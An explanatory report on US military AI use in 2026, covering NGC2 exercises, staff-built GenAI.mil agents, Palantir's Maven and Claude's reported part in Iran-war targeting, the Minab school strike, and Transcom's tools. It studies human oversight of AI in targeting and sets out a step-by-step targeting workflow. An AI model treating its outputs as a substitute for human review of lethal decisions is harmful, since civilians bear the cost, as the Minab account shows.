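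The Army chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead the common data layer for all units, and Lockheed Martin switched to helping install Anduril's product. In July about 10,000 people took part in a ten-day test at Fort Irwin in the California desert. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), whose reporter spent four days there, soldiers found the live location tracking useful, but hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications didn't show all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled the antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Ellis called the system "ready, but not done", and the acting Army chief of staff said the Army would drop parts that hadn't worked as advertised.

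The Army then began buying more of the system. On September 30 it awarded Anduril $162.8 million, in a contract that could reach $1.8 billion over five years, and it is paying nine other companies a combined $93.6 million for a year's work on applications (Military Times, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026). The first recipient is I Corps, the headquarters over both test divisions and the Army's main corps for the Pacific. Anduril expects the whole corps to have the system by the end of 2027, but says there is no "locked plan" for the divisions after that (Defense Daily, *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps*). In October, the head of the Army formation responsible for fielding said the timeline depends on available resources (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026).

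The Army has used NGC2 in repeated exercises and begun to field it more widely. Striveworks' chief executive says that thousands of soldiers depend on agentic AI "every day", but public accounts describe NGC2 being used in training and tests, not in real combat.

People still approved the fire missions in the exercises the Army has described. At Ivy Mass, algorithms sorted the observers' data and passed it to the artillery's software, and a fire support officer sent each mission to the guns, according to *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026). At Fort Irwin, soldiers in a command vehicle directed an uncrewed launcher and made the tactical decisions. The Army hasn't published how long officers reviewed each mission before sending it, or how many they rejected.

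## GenAI.mil and the agents that staff build for themselves

Companies wrote most of the software that soldiers tried in the NGC2 exercises. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website for its whole workforce, users build their own agents without needing to know how to program. Much of what they do on the site is ordinary office work, but some agents draft staff papers that inform a commander's decisions.

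### The platform and its users

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as its first model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the workforce that AI should be in its "battle rhythm every single day" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). During the abrupt launch, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers, and at least one senior Army official wondered whether hackers had put it there, according to Fortune (2026), which cites earlier reporting.

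Starshield AI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, until a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over limits on Claude's military use.

Officials have counted users in different ways. At the start of May 2026, the Department of War said over 1.3 million people had used the platform. On June 12, Emil Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). Eleven days later, the CDAO (2026) said 1.6 million people had ever used GenAI.mil. If both June figures were right, more than nine in ten of the people who had ever tried the site were using it daily, so Michael was probably quoting the running total. The September figure is easier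 to interpret because it covers a fixed period. More than 2 million people used the site in one week, according to Graham (2026).

### What counts as an agent

GenAI.mil added Gemini's Agent Designer, a tool for making agents, in March 2026. By mid-April users had built over 103,000 agents and run them in more than 1.1 million sessions, an unnamed Pentagon official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A session is one person using one agent once.

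The official also put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week, or fewer than two per agent. Popular agents account for thousands of sessions each, so many of the others must go unused. If fifty popular agents ran 2,000 sessions a week each, for example, the remaining 80,000 sessions would be spread over nearly 103,000 agents. The total of 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks is more than 220,000 a week, so use may have dropped after early curiosity faded. At 180,000 sessions a week, at most 15 percent of the platform's 1.2 million users at the time could have used an agent in a given week.

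The Department of War's release in May claimed "hundreds of thousands of agents in only five months". The tool had existed for less than two of those months, and at April's rate of building the total would have been about 150,000. Around the end of June, Cameron Stanley, the head of the AI office, said there were "more than 100,000" custom agents, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Both claims could be true, but an official with 200,000 agents to report would normally say so. The larger number may include more than custom agents, or it may be loose wording. The department hasn't said whether its totals include abandoned tests, copies and deleted agents.

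The number of agents also depends on how "agent" is defined. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* calls the products "custom AI assistants" that can perform "multi-step tasks". *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the tool, gives examples such as drafting meeting notes, writing award submissions and breaking a project into a checklist. Some of these need only a chat assistant that applies stored instructions and a few documents to whatever the user pastes in. Other assistants probably choose their own next steps, but the Pentagon hasn't published how many.

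### How a staff officer makes one

In a conversation with Agent Designer, the user describes a task in ordinary language, the software helps her work out what she wants, and then it builds the agent. As an invented example, suppose a captain in a brigade's supply section wants a first draft of the logistics estimate for each field exercise.

1. Instructions. She tells the agent to read the exercise order, list the soldiers, vehicles and days, calculate water and fuel, and flag any missing number without guessing it.
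2. Documents. She adds the section's table of planning figures and last year's estimate as a model of the format.
3. Tools. The agent needs to search the documents and do arithmetic, and it might also search the web. The Pentagon's and Google's launch notices mention several data sources but don't list the tools that an agent may call.
4. Testing. She runs the agent on an old exercise for which she knows the answer. It works out that 600 soldiers at 6 gallons of water a day for ten days need 36,000 gallons, which is right.
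5. Sharing. She passes it to other sections, and they can use it immediately.

The fifth step carries the most risk. A colleague uses the agent for a desert exercise, where the proper figure is 8 gallons and the soldiers need 48,000. The draft is neat and its arithmetic is correct, but it comes up 12,000 gallons short because the captain's table assumed mild weather. She knew this, but the colleague never opened the table. By then the captain may have moved to another post, leaving nobody to maintain an agent that people still use.

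The 418th Contracting Support Brigade in Texas put three agents into use on April 8, 2026, according to DVIDS's *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support*. One helps write market research reports, one drafts statements of the work a contractor must do, and one reviews those statements. Other contracting offices can copy the agents' instructions. If the drafting and reviewing agents run on the same model, the reviewer may miss what the drafter left out, so the contract specialist's own reading still matters.

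### What these agents can and cannot reach

The Pentagon has cleared the site for Impact Level 5, its highest level for unclassified data. Users can give an agent sensitive material such as internal memos and contract papers, but not classified plans, intelligence or target lists. Separate agreements cover AI on classified networks, and Stanley said in the summer that he was looking at extending GenAI.mil to higher classification levels.

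GenAI.mil's reach in unclassified work is growing. In June the AI office moved its policy search tool, with more than 50,000 defense documents, onto the site. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Mapes, the office's principal deputy, described GenAI.mil in October as a way to bring models to data that people previously couldn't use effectively. Gemini also checks its answers against stored Google search results, which should reduce fabricated answers, but BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that some service members feared the web material could corrupt their results.

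An agent that reads many unclassified files can also produce something that should be secret. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical system that combines maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment information. If someone asked it which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the answer would amount to a list of weak points that appears in none of the source files, Lee warned in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A rule about what goes into the platform wouldn't catch this, because every input is allowed.

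### The XVIII Airborne Corps' operations orders

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters at Fort Bragg in North Carolina that commands several divisions, has reportedly used generative AI to write corps- and division-level operations orders for Southern Command's area, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean. The source is an unnamed Pentagon official in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026), who said the work took about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months.

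The task suits a language model in some ways. An operations order follows a fixed format, and a division's order repeats much of the corps' order above it, including the mission and the commander's intent. Software can copy that text into the division's order and detect conflicts, for example when the corps wants an airfield by day four but the division plans to take it on day five. It can also hide the conflict by changing the division's date to day four, even though the division chose day five because its fuel arrives then.

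The official didn't say what people checked, who compared the drafts with the source data, or how much of the text was kept. The official also didn't say whether the staff used an agent or just a chat window. Operations orders for a real region usually contain secret material, which GenAI.mil couldn't hold, so the staff may have drafted only the unclassified parts there or used another system as well.

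The baseline is also uncertain. Either the staff also cut much of the time spent on meetings, coordination and approval to finish in six weeks, or they compared six weeks of drafting with the entire old process. A deadline could account for some of the gain without AI.

Lt. Col. Crystal Hines, the 1st Armored Division's chief logistics officer, said her team uses AI for initial drafts of operation orders and saves roughly five days of preparation, according to the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*. Her claim is easier to believe than the Pentagon official's because she gave her name, specified the step and claimed to save days rather than months. It is still the unit's own estimate, with no comparison group.

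### Technical experts inside the units

The AI office announced a GenAI.mil Task Force on May 21, 2026 (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). Two captains lead it, Ryan Hetrick of the Army and Anthony McHugh of the Air Force. The task force places technical experts in operational units to watch how people work and build tools with them. The first units included the XVIII Airborne Corps and its 82nd Airborne Division, where the task force aimed to cut workflows "from days to minutes", according to a Pentagon post cited in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The claim about the corps' orders appeared more than two weeks before the announcement, so it's unclear whether these experts had any part in the orders.

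Hetrick gave more specific results in November. In a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, his team and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. Another agent, which wrote spot reports (short messages about an event that has just happened) for the White House's World Cup task force, cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the builder's own figures. If the 90 seconds includes checking a report against what the person on the scene said, it leaves an official little time to do so.

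Having an expert sit beside the cyber officers still makes sense. The expert can learn which of their 100 hours went into copying data and which into judgment, and the officers can spot an absurd result on the first day. The task force also trains champions in the units to spread the tools. But a few experts can't sit with the builders of 100,000 agents, and most users build theirs alone.

### Keeping track of the agents

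Pentagon leaders badly want the savings. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that the department had lost "really good people" to its resignation program while the war with Iran added work. He described a short-handed team that used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and called the result its best in five years. He didn't identify the report and conceded that there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains. He also said that staff were under pressure to use the tool, so the number of users is a poor measure of its usefulness.

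In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Defense Department intelligence security official welcomed the chance for people to build their own agents but said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

At half an hour per agent, about 26 people could read the instructions of all 103,000 agents in a year. But the reviews would soon be out of date, because users change the instructions and documents and companies replace the models the agents run on. The department could start with the agents that matter most. It already counts sessions, so it can presumably see which agents thousands of people rely on. It would also need to find agents that only a few people use but for serious work, since an agent that somebody ran once to draft a division's order deserves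 more attention than one that fills in travel forms every day.

The safeguards officials have described apply mainly to the platform. The Pentagon official who spoke to Breaking Defense pointed to the Impact Level 5 authorization, and Robert Malpass, a deputy chief of the AI office, praised the team that tests workflows containing AI. The authorization shows that the system protects its data, but not that an agent's output, such as a captain's water table for the desert, is correct. People are supposed to review drafts before submitting them, and the department offers free training. Officials have published totals, but no inventory of each agent's owner, purpose and data, and they haven't described a rule requiring approval before an agent's maker shares it.

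Army Cyber Command takes a different approach to its own, more specialized agents. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that the people who work with the agents check their work daily, retrain them when necessary and decide task by task what an agent may do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, all the work has a human in the loop. The command can do this because, as a single command, it knows which agents it has and who is responsible for each.

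### A false report about a Chinese ship

The best-documented military failure involved a chatbot, though nobody has shown that the chatbot ran on GenAI.mil. In spring 2026 a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which summarizes a CNN investigation, reports that US forces prepared to board the ship and already had aircraft in the air. Officials called off the operation once they discovered the mistake. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Standard's *Flawed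 AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The use of secret intelligence suggests it wasn't GenAI.mil, which isn't cleared for such material. But many staff-built agents are meant for the analyst's second step, putting a finding into the official format. Readers of military reports judge them partly by their form, and a badly sourced claim used to look rough because its author had been in a hurry. When software does the formatting, a commander can no longer tell from the page how much work went into the report.

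## The Maven Smart System and its use in targeting

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is an official battle-management platform with access to secret intelligence. It shows forces and targets in one picture and helps staff assign tasks and weapons. US forces used it to choose targets in Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Public records of Thunderforge and NGC2 cover only tests and exercises.

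### The layers of the platform

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to have software label objects in drone video. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and now heads the Pentagon's AI office, explained its purpose by saying that people who stare at screens for 16 hours a day "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). Google was the first partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Palantir then built a much larger product around the image recognition.

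| Layer | What it does | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Bring in drone video, satellite images, radar, ship and flight tracks and intelligence reports, from more than 150 sources by Palantir's count | Drone video from 2017, the rest over the following years |
| Image recognition | Finds objects in pictures and labels them | 2017 |
| Ontology | Connects each piece of data to a real unit, place or piece of equipment | After Palantir took over |
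| Workflow screens | Carry a target from detection through weapon choice to an order | Over the following years |
| Language models | Let users question the data in ordinary language | Outside suppliers' tools from June 2024, Claude since 2024 or 2025 |

The ontology is the least familiar layer. Palantir describes it as "an operational layer" that connects datasets and models to their real-world counterparts (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Suppose a drone films a truck at nine o'clock, a listening post locates a radio signal on the same road ten minutes later, and a week-old report places an air-defense battery nearby. Three separate systems would store these as three entries. The ontology can attach them all to one record, "third launcher of that battery", which also includes the launcher's range and parent unit. An officer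 who clicks on the launcher sees all of this information together.

If someone files a building under the wrong owner, every screen that draws on the record shows the error. If the correction is in a database that Maven doesn't read, Maven users won't see it. Image recognition offers limited protection because a picture of a building's roof rarely shows who works inside.

Language models were added to Maven last. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which is built into Maven, lets users type questions about operational data and get answers in prose, according to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organization. Heather Roff of the Center for Naval Analyses, the main author of the Pentagon's AI ethics principles of 2020, told WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* that Anthropic's Claude had been a component of Maven "since 2024, 2025". Users have also built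 their own tools on top of Maven, including summarizing bots that Transportation Command made during the Iran war. The Pentagon's Agent Network project began only in June 2026.

### One detection, from the map to the strike

Stanley's demonstration is the clearest official account of how the screens work. He gave it at a Palantir event, and the company uploaded the video, which a former senior defense official called an "extended Palantir commercial". The steps below follow an invented missile launcher and combine what Stanley showed with press descriptions of the people involved.

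1. Detection. A drone passes over a road, and the image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a truck. Blue outlines on the same map mark friendly forces and places that nobody may strike.
2. Review. An analyst looks at the picture and at whatever the ontology has attached to it, and decides whether the truck is a launcher. In the demonstration, three clicks turned an object on the map into a detection, which then moved into a workflow.
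3. Nomination. The software assembles the position, the unit and earlier reports, and can rank the launcher against other candidates. Intelligence staff decide whether it belongs on the target list.
4. Options. A function called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes aircraft, ships and munitions. A weaponeer, the specialist who matches weapons to targets, checks the match, and a lawyer tells the commander what the strike may lead to.
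5. Approval. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, selects one option.
6. Order. The software turns the selected option into a task. Operations staff send it to a crew, and the crew launches.
7. Assessment. The software helps compare the site before and after, and people decide whether to strike again.

Stanley described the middle of this sequence as moving from identifying a target to a course of action to "actioning that target", all in one system. DefenseScoop's account of the demonstration doesn't mention a lawyer, or a separate approval between selecting an option and acting on it. Stanley was demonstrating software, so this doesn't mean that commands skip those steps. But a screen that offers "select" and then "action" could lead users to treat approval as just another click.

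A user starts each step in the demonstration, so most of Maven is not an agent. Maven does save labor. Stanley said the process he showed had once taken hours, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Tom's Hardware repeats a statement by the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It also repeats the claim that the XVIII Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

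Both claims are about volume, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the targets in either case were correct. A cell of 2,000 people included many who copied data between systems, work that could be cut without loss. It also included people who knew one district or one type of equipment well, and some of them caught mistakes.

### What Claude did in the war with Iran

Officials have confirmed on the record that Maven was central to Epic Fury. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Officials haven't described the part that language models played, so the evidence about Claude comes mainly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

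The Washington Post published the most detailed early account in the first week of March. The News International's reprint, *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), reports that the military used the most advanced AI it had ever taken to war to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Oninvest's summary, *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, reports that during the planning, Maven with Claude inside it suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Two of the Post's sources said that most US military units used the combination daily. Hvylya repeated the Post's statement that the pairing had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". The Post's sources also linked the platform to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

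Other accounts give Claude a smaller part. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), an analysis that draws on The Economist's defense editor Shashank Joshi, describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other modules and does not directly make targeting recommendations. The article notes that Maven could fuse data and assess bomb damage before language models existed. According to Futurism, The New York Times' sources said Claude worked with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers.

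These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Post's sources were describing the whole system and Joshi was describing one part of it. For example, an officer might type a request for all coastal radars that haven't moved in a week. The language model would turn the request into database queries, the ontology would return forty records, another module would rank them, and the model would write the summary. One observer could say that Claude suggested forty targets and another that it passed messages between modules. Under either description, the model's interpretation of the request affects the results. If its query left out truck-mounted radars, the officer would get an incomplete list with no indication that anything was missing.

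Air Force Times makes the more serious claim that Claude drafted automated legal justifications for each strike. Defense One doesn't mention such drafts and describes a lawyer advising the commander. A lawyer who starts from a finished justification has to look for what it omits, which is harder than building the case from the facts. It isn't known whether military lawyers used such drafts, or how.

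Some commentary on Claude's role in the campaign is inference. The Soufan Center called its use "highly likely" based on how Maven is built, and Roff told WBUR that she was speculating about the Iran strikes. The companies and the Pentagon have said little. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets, but both it and the Pentagon declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed in the war. The former official who disliked Stanley's video denied that AI was running the war. The day before the campaign began, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use, so neither the company nor the Pentagon had much reason to talk about the model's successes.

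Reading may be the task where staff had the least choice about using software. Officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At two minutes a page, reading that much would take people 200,000 hours, or almost 17,000 readers working twelve-hour shifts. Officials didn't say which models process the text, though those models largely determine which pages an analyst opens.

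### The pace of strikes and the time for review

Several counts of the targets roughly agree. US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first 96. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 for the first 13 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's total of 13,000 in 38 days. According to Al-Monitor, the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Most of these numbers come from the military, and they don't show whether a base with ten buildings counts as one target or ten.

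The table divides the 1,440 minutes in each day by the number of targets. This assumes that review teams work around the clock, review one target at a time, and finish on the day of the strike, and that every target they review is struck.

| Period | Targets per day | Minutes per target, one team | Minutes per target, ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1.4 | 14 |
| First 13 days, average | 462 | 3.1 | 31 |
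| All 38 days, average | 342 | 4.2 | 42 |

None of the assumptions is quite right. Staff picked many of the first day's targets before the war, so they had more time than the first row implies. Reviewers who reject half the targets have to review twice as many to approve the same number, which halves the time for each. The number of teams matters more than anything else in the table, but it isn't public.

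The pace alone doesn't prove that reviewers approved targets without real scrutiny. If a lawyer spent half an hour on each target, 342 targets would take 171 hours a day, or 15 lawyers working twelve-hour shifts. A large headquarters could manage that. The first day's 1,000 targets would need 42 lawyers if they had to review them all in one day. The share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected and the time they spent on each would settle the matter, but the Pentagon has published only counts of targets struck.

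Maven can suggest targets far faster than people can review them. At 1,000 an hour, it would produce 24,000 in a day, 70 times as many as US forces struck on an average day. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need almost 17 hours to get through one hour's output. Either staff run the software far below its capacity, or a ranking removes most candidates before a person looks at them, as happened with the 6,000 options in the Air Force's DASH trials.

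### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Early reports gave a death toll of at least 175. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

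The first findings reached the press in March, when people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators were still examining whether AI models or other technical tools had played a part. Unnamed officials thought AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and suggested human error, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Times report. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about AI, Hegseth's office referred the question to Central Command, which declined to answer while the investigation was open.

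A fuller account followed in September. Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described it to Bloomberg, whose article the Los Angeles Times carried. They asked not to be named, and they said that they could share only part of what they knew. They described many smaller failures instead of one decisive mistake:

- The main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed that walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017.
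- An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, which shortened the time for finalizing targets. With Maven, staff did in several minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts.
- Some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. They expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it isn't clear why.
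- Nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site. Such a review wasn't mandatory but had become routine. The Pentagon had cut those teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's from ten people to one.

The site entered Maven under its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. The officials' published remarks don't specify whether software or staff recommended it, and they don't mention Claude in connection with the site. The Asser Institute, a Dutch center for international law, had concluded earlier in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that Claude was unlikely to be the main cause.

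According to both the March and September statements, the wrong classification came from human intelligence work done years earlier. According to the September statement, some people later in the process also assumed the software would catch such an error.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to expect more of a tool than its contract promises. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it. Some Central Command staff had wrongly believed they already had such a check. One person familiar with the work said the function has already caught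 some anomalies.

Three sources told CNN that commanders had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the Minab school strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

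The Pentagon has not published its own report on the strike. In October, sources said that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The investigation was officially still going on. Until the report is published, everything known about Maven's part in the strike comes from unnamed officials and a company defending its product.

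### The argument about speed

The military's first argument for speed is that it limits enemy attacks. Planners wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, since a launcher that US forces destroy in the first hour cannot later fire at American troops or a Gulf city. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI lets his planners do in seconds what used to take hours or days. Stanley's older argument about tired analysts is also good, since a person in the sixteenth hour of watching video is not a reliable safeguard either.

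A March analysis in Defense One takes the opposite view of the same facts, arguing that at Minab the military acquired targets faster than it could verify them. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, but they can do so properly only if someone has had time to check the list they select from. The article was published before the fuller account of the investigation. That account supports the article's main point about compressed time but adds causes unrelated to software, such as the cuts to the civilian-harm teams.

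Speed matters most against a moving target, such as a launcher on the road, and least against a building that has been on a target list for a decade. Hundreds of missiles must land at about the same time in an opening strike, but officers can review hundreds of targets without rushing if they start early enough. Whoever sets the deadline is responsible for any decision to skip the check on a fixed target, since faster software doesn't make skipping it necessary.

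Faster software could even let a staff check each target for longer while handling more of them. Suppose a staff spends an hour on each target, 50 minutes gathering information and ten checking it, and software cuts the gathering to two minutes. The staff could then handle five targets an hour with the same ten-minute check, or three an hour with an 18-minute check. Gathering the information by hand also served as a check, so the staff would need to spend some of the saved time on extra checking just to be as careful as before. The investigators' account suggests that before February 28 the saved time went to handling more targets.

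The Defense One article also questions whether the targets added up to a strategy. Joshi said the campaign showed "operational excellence" but lacked a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. Spending more time reviewing individual targets would not reveal that problem.

### From a project to a permanent program

Ten days into the war, on March 9, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September, with its own place in the budget and an entry in the department's five-year spending plan. According to Palantir, the image-recognition work that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over in 2023 was already a program of record under the name Maven. The new order covered the wider platform. Feinberg also gave the department until early April to move oversight of the platform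 from that agency to the Pentagon's AI office, and he put the Army in charge of future contracts with Palantir.

According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the memo gives Maven a central place in the effort to connect all the services' sensors, weapons and commanders. Feinberg also promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. Those would be valuable, but it is odd that they would come after the system has helped choose thousands of targets.

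Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the schedule was aggressive for a program that had grown so quickly. She expected the new status to push the services to train people properly, but she also credited Maven's success to its having "very little structure" and wondered whether formal status would stifle it. The former senior official who spoke to DefenseScoop worried more about what the platform might become. Maven can now generate targets for people to review, this person said, but as a permanent command system it could become the place where the military does the targeting itself. The official also said the Pentagon could be tied to Palantir for a decade.

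Maven has spread quickly. The Pentagon signed a contract for up to $480 million in May 2024, initially for five combatant commands, and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. By March 2026 every combatant command used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and NATO had its own version. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. Earlier figures are less consistent. Tom's Hardware reported 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024, which implies about 5,000 then. Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress that same year that there were "tens of thousands". Some of these counts probably include everyone with an account.

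In August 2025 the Marine Corps gave Maven to dozens of units, but only on the military's secret network. Since an agreement of October 1, 2026, every Marine command, including the reserves, can use it on any network the command has access to. About 5,500 Marines used the system in one month last summer, and the Corps now files its routine situation reports through a Maven application. Elsewhere in the department, staff use Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting, Stanley told Edwards. Budget analysts and targeting officers can therefore work in the same software, although a wrong entry does far more harm in targeting.

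It is unclear whether the department met Feinberg's deadline. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the transition as an order to be carried out. In late November, Vincent mentioned the directive without reporting that the transition was complete.

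## Transportation Command's agents in the Iran war

U.S. Transportation Command (Transcom), which carries troops, cargo and patients for all the other combatant commands, used Maven for transport rather than strikes in Operation Epic Fury. During the war, its analysts built new tools on the platform within days, and the command has called some of them AI agents. The tools supported real missions, but nearly all the detail about them comes from Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer.

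### Analysts on the operations floor

Transcom has a modeling and engineering center, the Joint Distribution Process Analysis Center. Its staff used to work in a different building and received problems by email. When the war began, the command's leaders moved data scientists and engineers onto the floor of the global operations center for the first time. There they could see on screens where forces were moving and where each side was attacking.

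Operators brought the team problems. Samuelson wanted a first working version of each app within 24 hours, and the team then revised it as comments came in. He told Vincent that the team built roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks.

The team could work that fast partly because it already knew Maven and had much of the flight and cargo data in it. The command had begun using the platform by 2025, at the urging of its commander, Gen. Randall Reed, and its operations directorate, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025). Samuelson said the analysis center was the first part of Transcom to adopt it.

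The Maven team had used the same method earlier. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) described engineers who sat with military users to study their work, and claimed that Epic Fury was validating the approach. He once led Maven, so he was praising his own method. Its strength, as with the GenAI.mil Task Force, is that it puts experts beside the people who need the tools. The weakness is that building two new tools a day leaves little time for testing, and operators can only report the mistakes they notice.

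### Reading cables for closed bases

Transcom's political adviser had to keep up with State Department cables, the formal messages between embassies and Washington. Some contained limits on US forces' access (using a place), basing (keeping aircraft there) or overflight (crossing a country's airspace). The embedded team built a tool that collected the cables, picked out those likely to affect the command and summarized them. The tool also wrote its own reports and answered questions. Without it, people would have had to sift through hundreds of pages as they arrived.

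Spain's restrictions had details that a summary can lose. By March 3, Spain had refused the use of its Rota and Morón bases for missions linked to the strikes, and the United States had moved 15 aircraft, including tankers, out of them (MercoPress, *Trump threatens to cut off all trade with Spain after base refusal*, 2026). On March 25 the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said Spain had also rejected all flight plans related to the operation, including those of refueling aircraft. He made an exception for emergencies, according to JNS's *Spain closes airspace to U.S. air traffic related to Iran war*.

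A tool might shorten all this to "Spain closed to US military aircraft." Planners could then needlessly route a cargo flight unconnected to Iran around Spain, or leave Spanish runways off a crew's list of emergency fields. If the summary instead mentioned the two bases but not the airspace, planners would discover the mistake sooner, because Spain would reject the flight plan and the flight would be delayed.

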